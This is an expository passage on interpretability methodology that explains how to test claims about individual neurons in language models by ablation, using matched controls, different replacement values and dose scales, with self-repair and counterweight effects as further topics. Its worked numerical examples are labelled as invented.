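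Making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to understand but the model worse at prediction. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than Llama's 8 billion. The circuits found in a sparse model also describe only that model. Gao and colleagues had preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but researchers studying a model already in use mostly have to work with the neurons it has.

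## Testing neuron-level claims by ablation

A claim about what a neuron does should let researchers predict what will happen when they switch it off. Most of the ablations described so far tested only whether removing the chosen neurons does more damage than removing others. In a stricter test, researchers first use their account of the neuron to predict the size of the change, choose comparison neurons, and decide which behaviours should stay the same. Then they ablate the neuron and compare the predicted change with the observed one.

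### From a description to a number

Suppose a neuron helps a model choose "are" over "is". (The numbers here are invented.) Through its output weights, each unit of activation adds 0.32 logits to the lead of "are" over "is". The neuron's activation is 4 on a test sentence and averages 1.5 over many sentences. Mean ablation replaces 4 with 1.5, so the lead should fall by 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.80 logits. Zero ablation replaces 4 with 0, so the lead should fall by 4 × 0.32 = 1.28 logits. Researchers therefore have to choose the replacement value before they can make a prediction.

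The table gives mean-ablation results for A and three other neurons in its layer. Each has a comparison neuron with similar activity and weight length.

| Neuron | Predicted fall in lead | Observed fall | Fall for the comparison neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The predicted ranking is correct, and the correlation between prediction and observation is perfect, but every observed effect is only 40% of the predicted size. Guessing the average observed fall (0.155) for all four neurons would have given about a sixth of the squared error of the account's predictions.

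This kind of error can lead to a wrong prediction of the model's output. If "are" leads "is" by 1.2 logits, the predicted total fall of 1.55 from removing all four neurons should make the model switch to "is". The observed effects total only 0.62, so if they are additive, the model still chooses "are". A ranking is good enough for deciding which neurons to examine next, but a neuron-level model should also be judged on the size of its errors.

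### Choosing comparison neurons

Random neurons are a weak baseline for ablation, because many of them are barely active on the text in question or have short weight vectors. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, cites pruning research that found the summed absolute weights of a feature map (a group of neurons applying one filter) to be among the best signals of its importance. Removing neurons with large weights may therefore do more damage, regardless of what they represent. Comparison neurons should match the chosen ones in layer, activity and weight vector length.

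Few ablation studies use control neurons matched on layer, activity and weight length. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked GPT-2's neurons from the weights alone, by how strongly each one's output feeds into five induction heads, which continue repeated text. Mean-ablating the top 1,000 neurons, or 2.7% of the total, removed 19.5% of the model's gain from induction. Ablating each of five random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer removed a median of 0.1% and a maximum of 0.9%. This is good evidence that the weights can identify neurons that contribute to induction, although differences in activity or weight length could explain part of the gap.

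Removing the 100 top-ranked neurons destroyed less than 1% of the gain, so the ranking did not identify a few neurons on which the gain depends. Ablating the top 1,000 also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats, so these neurons help predict ordinary text as well.

Researchers can also restore activations instead of removing them. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports restoring the activations of 256 of 353,280 neurons in prompts containing a negation. This made the answer that fits the prompt without the negation 4.05 nats more likely and the alternative 2.47 nats less likely. The normalised shift in the gap between the two answers was 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons.

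The best 256 neurons for one type of fact overlapped by only 21.5% on average with the best 256 overall. An explanation based on one type of fact may fail on another, so the ablation test should include types of fact that were not used to choose the neurons.

### Behaviours that should stay the same

Removing some neurons damages everything a model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking just three neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters raised its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by up to about 46 nats. (The paper counts over 1.1 billion neurons in this model, far more than its MLPs could contain, so it must define neurons more broadly than MLP units.) A model this damaged fails every test, so someone who ran only a grammar test could easily mistake these for grammar neurons.

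In a transformer trained on Sudoku, some neurons seem to commit the model to filling a particular cell when only one digit fits there. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tests this on 1,000 boards where two cells were ready to fill, by mean-ablating the neurons for the cell the model was about to choose.

The correct digit's logit for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. Both measurements come from the same run and board, so general damage to the model can't explain the difference. Most behaviours in language models don't have such a closely matched comparison, so researchers have to use separate benchmarks instead.

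### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero and mean ablation both replace an activation with a constant. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that this is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adjusting the biases of the next layer. All constants therefore remove the same information about the input and differ only in how they change those biases. In the paper's experiments on small image classifiers, zero ablation was less harmful after training with dropout, but mean ablation was sometimes less harmful after training with a penalty on squared weights.

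Zero ablation and mean ablation can both set a neuron to a value it never takes. Suppose a neuron's activation is −2 on 60% of tokens and 3 on the other 40%. Its mean is 0, so both methods replace the activation with 0, an input that later layers never normally receive from this neuron. Peak ablation instead uses the neuron's most common value, here −2.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), proposed peak ablation and compared it with the older methods. They sorted each neuron's activations into narrow bins and replaced the neuron's activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in each model.

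| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did slightly less damage in the three text models, but some of the differences are no larger than the variation between random choices of neurons. With 90% of the neurons ablated, RoBERTa had 11.2% accuracy after zero ablation but only 6.4% after peak ablation. Resampling did much more damage with 50% ablated, partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Values from ordinary inputs would probably do less damage.

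These attention neurons are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs and have no activation function, so the results may not carry over to MLP neurons. For example, the most common activation of a ReLU neuron that is usually off is zero, so peak ablation and zero ablation are the same.

Li and Janson instead search for the constant that does the least damage. Their method, optimal ablation, starts from the mean and uses gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's on a given task. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

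Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the remaining damage from the other three methods to spoofing, in which the replacement value inserts misleading information. If they are right, most of the damage from zero ablation here came from spoofing rather than from the loss of information.

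The choice of ablation method also changed the ranking of components. The reference ranking came from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. This ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean ablation and resampling, and only 0.59 with that from zero ablation. The components were attention heads and whole MLPs, so these figures may not hold for single neurons.

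Optimal ablation isn't the right choice for every claim. If a neuron's function is to add a constant to the stream, optimal ablation replaces its output with that same constant and measures no damage, whereas zero ablation would reveal the contribution. There can also be practical reasons to use zero ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studied neurons in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It found that mean ablation gave more variable results, and used zero ablation for the remaining experiments. But consistent results don't show that a method measures the right thing, because the method can also disturb the network in a consistent way.

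### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October, put all these replacement values on one scale. They pair each input with a partner that has the opposite answer, such as a true and a false version of the same statement. If a neuron's activation is a on the input and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2. A replacement value v then gives the dose

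λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

The dose is 1 if the activation stays the same, 0 if it moves to the midpoint, and −1 if it takes the partner's value. At the midpoint, the activation no longer distinguishes the two statements.

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and makes it twice as strong. Because neither ablation removes the signal, an account that perfectly predicts the effect of removing it could still seem to fail both tests.

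A smaller intervention can test a narrower claim. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) introduces "crushing", which replaces the size of every entry in a neuron's weight vector with the average size but keeps each entry's sign. The weights (3, −1, 2, −2) become (2, −2, 2, −2). This change is a third as long as the original vector, and for normally distributed weights it would be about 60% as long, whereas zero ablation removes the whole vector. Crushing tests whether the exact sizes of the weights matter, so the network can work just as well after a neuron is crushed even if that neuron is essential.

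### Clamping only the negative values

An ablation can also remove part of a neuron's range. SiLU and GELU can output small negative values where ReLU outputs zero. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), published at ICLR 2026, tested whether language models use these values.

They selected neurons by their pre-activations, the weighted sums that enter the activation function (in a gated model, the gate inputs). For each neuron, they rescaled these values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured their Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which is roughly how far the values would have to move to match that distribution. Neurons with the largest distances, called Wasserstein neurons, tend to produce very different values for similar inputs.

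In each layer, the intervention set negative pre-activations to zero for the top 1% of these neurons and left positive pre-activations unchanged. In a gated model, this removes only the small contributions that neurons make when their gates are closed. Yet clamping 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled that of Qwen3 8B.

For comparison, Kong and colleagues clamped an equal number of random neurons. In a second comparison, they clamped the neurons closest to a normal distribution, adding more until perplexity rose as much as it had with the Wasserstein neurons. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

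The grammar tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Only clamping the Wasserstein neurons reduced accuracy substantially, though less in Qwen than in the other two models. On eight benchmarks of science, reading and common sense, clamping the perplexity-matched neurons did more damage. In Llama, it raised errors by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the Wasserstein neurons. The exception was TruthfulQA, where errors rose by 2 points with the perplexity-matched neurons and 5 with the Wasserstein neurons. Clamping random neurons made no appreciable difference.

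Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is much stronger evidence than a drop in grammar alone, because general damage of the kind seen in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* would harm both abilities. But the two halves of the result are not independent, because the interventions were matched for perplexity. In Llama, clamping the Wasserstein neurons increased surprise more than the control did on words like determiners and auxiliaries. Since the total increase was about the same, the control must have increased surprise more on other words. That alone might produce some contrast between grammar and the other benchmarks.

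Further experiments fit the same account. Clamping neurons in early layers harmed grammar most. In Llama's first four layers, it raised errors by 20% on words such as "ever", which usually need a negative context. In Pythia 1.4B, the researchers clamped the same neurons at different points in training. The further the neurons' distributions were from a normal distribution, the more clamping them harmed grammar. The comparison neurons showed little or no such trend.

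One neuron in Pythia shows how negative values can carry information. Of the ten pairs of similar inputs that it separated most, eight had negative pre-activations for both inputs. For example, it gave "for" and "the" very different values. After GELU, the more negative value is close to zero and the less negative one is not, so later layers can distinguish the two inputs. A description based only on the neuron's positive activations would leave out this difference.

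But the account predicts only which abilities should suffer, not by how much. The perplexity-matched neurons weren't matched to the tested neurons in activity or weight length, and there were 20 to 50 times as many of them. The experiment supports a special role for the tested neurons in grammar, but it would be better evidence for a numerical model of those neurons if it had started with such a model.

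### Testing neurons that write against what they read

Oh and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, *Weakening neurons: An input-output functionality in transformers with outsize influence*. Its title attributes outsize influence to weakening neurons, which write against what they read.

We can use the weights to make a definite prediction about an ablation. If a neuron changes the stream by −1.6 along its reader, as in the earlier example, then zeroing it should raise that component by 1.6. Predicting whether that improves or worsens the model's answer also requires knowing what later layers do with the component. In a gated model, we also need the gate's actual value, because a negative gate reverses the neuron's effect.

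Matching is especially important for a claim of outsize influence, because the neurons in GPT-2 that fire most often are mostly weakening ones and have more opportunities to affect the output. A comparison with random neurons would therefore exaggerate the effect of opposition. Oh and colleagues used matched neurons when they reversed writers, but reversing a writer is different from removing the neuron.

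### Selective neurons that hardly matter

A neuron-level model can predict a neuron's activations well and still be wrong about its effect on the network's output. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* reports that most neurons had little effect, and that a neuron's selectivity for one class, such as cats, was not strongly correlated with the loss of accuracy from removing it. Many researchers had expected the selective neurons to be the important ones.

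This is possible because a neuron's selectivity doesn't determine the size of its output weights. A neuron could respond to every cat and nothing else, but have output weights close to zero. Another could respond to many classes and have a large effect on all of them.

The same gap appears in how researchers rank components in language models. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two scores for what it calls neurons, the individual coordinates of attention heads. The first, information gain, is calculated by sorting a neuron's activations into eight bins and measuring how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether a question concerns networks. If half of the questions do, and the bin always identifies which ones, the gain is 1 bit. The second score is how much zeroing the neuron lowers the correct answer's log-probability.

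The two rankings can disagree because information gain doesn't involve the model's output. A description of what activates a neuron can therefore be accurate even if ablating the neuron has no effect. The lack of an effect does refute the claim that the model relies on that neuron, unless something else compensated for the loss.

### When later components compensate

McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect, and Ahmad and colleagues review several other cases. In GPT-2 small, one attention head suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting, so when an earlier component stops promoting that token, the head suppresses it less. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in late MLPs that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. In the most systematic study to that point, they concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably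 has no single mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their view, the later component was already opposing the earlier one in proportion to the earlier one's signal, so the opposition disappears along with the signal rather than the later component reacting to the damage. They call such a later component a counterweight.

Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the correct answer's lead and a counterweight responds to its signal by subtracting 3. Removing the signal also removes the counterweight's response, so the lead falls by 2, or 40% of the neuron's direct effect of 5. This is the same ratio as in the invented table. Now suppose there is no counterweight, but a backup adds 3 when the signal is gone. The lead again falls by 2, so full ablation can't distinguish the two explanations. Removing only half of the signal can distinguish them, because the lead falls by 1 with the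 counterweight and by 2.5 with the backup if the backup is still off.

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons responsible for 53 to 57% of the verdict. They then altered the core by different amounts and measured how much 81 later components contributed. They had selected these components, which were neurons, coordinates of attention heads and other fixed output directions, because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

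If a component is a standing counterweight, its contribution E should follow a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is negative for a counterweight. With own = 1 and γ = −1.5, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 1 when the core's signal is gone and 2.5 when it is reversed. It looks as if the component has changed sides, but γ hasn't changed.

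Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it unchanged to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was at most 9% of the component's range. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

The prediction was fixed before the measurement, which is the right order for a test. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so many smooth curves would also have passed the test, as the paper acknowledges. The lines also stop fitting the data beyond −1, where the response levels off, which is a practical reason to avoid zero ablation when zero corresponds to a dose of −2.

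The weights help predict the order of the slopes, but not their signs or exact sizes. The better a core neuron's writer lined up with a later component's input weights, the larger that component's slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Because the researchers chose components linked to truth words on one task, the share of counterweights is weak evidence about other behaviours. In the GPT-2 circuit for completing a sentence with the correct name, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, but it is too early to say that counterweights explain self-repair in general.

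### Finding the part that failed

When a prediction is wrong, researchers can check each step between the input and the output. For the invented neuron A, they would first compare its predicted activation with its real activation in the intact model, which needs no ablation. Suppose the predicted activation is 4, the real one is 2.5, and the neuron's mean is 1.5. Mean ablation then removes 1 unit instead of the predicted 2.5. The description of what the neuron responds to is therefore wrong, and that error alone explains why the effect is 40% of the predicted size.

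If the activation is right, the next step is to measure the direct effect while holding every later write fixed. Suppose it is 0.79, close to the predicted 0.80. The account of neuron A's direct effect is then accurate, and later layers must be responsible for the missing 60%. Setting the neuron to several strengths between full and zero can show whether those layers respond in proportion. If they do, adding a proportional offset to the model may be enough. Researchers should test the improved model on neurons they haven't ablated yet, since a factor of 0.4 fitted to A, B, C and D will fit those four by construction. If the later response switches on at some threshold, the model needs a rule for when that happens. If it appears only when several neurons are missing, researchers need to ablate neurons jointly.

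Repeating the ablation with another replacement value can reveal a different problem. Zeroing neuron A moves its activation by 4 units, and mean ablation moves it by 2.5. If the network responds in proportion, an observed fall of 0.32 under mean ablation should become about 0.51 under zero ablation. Suppose the fall is 3 instead. One possible explanation is that neuron A's activation is never below 1 on ordinary text, so later layers were never trained with it at zero. The extra fall would then come from giving those layers an unfamiliar value, and would not be evidence of what neuron A does in the intact network.
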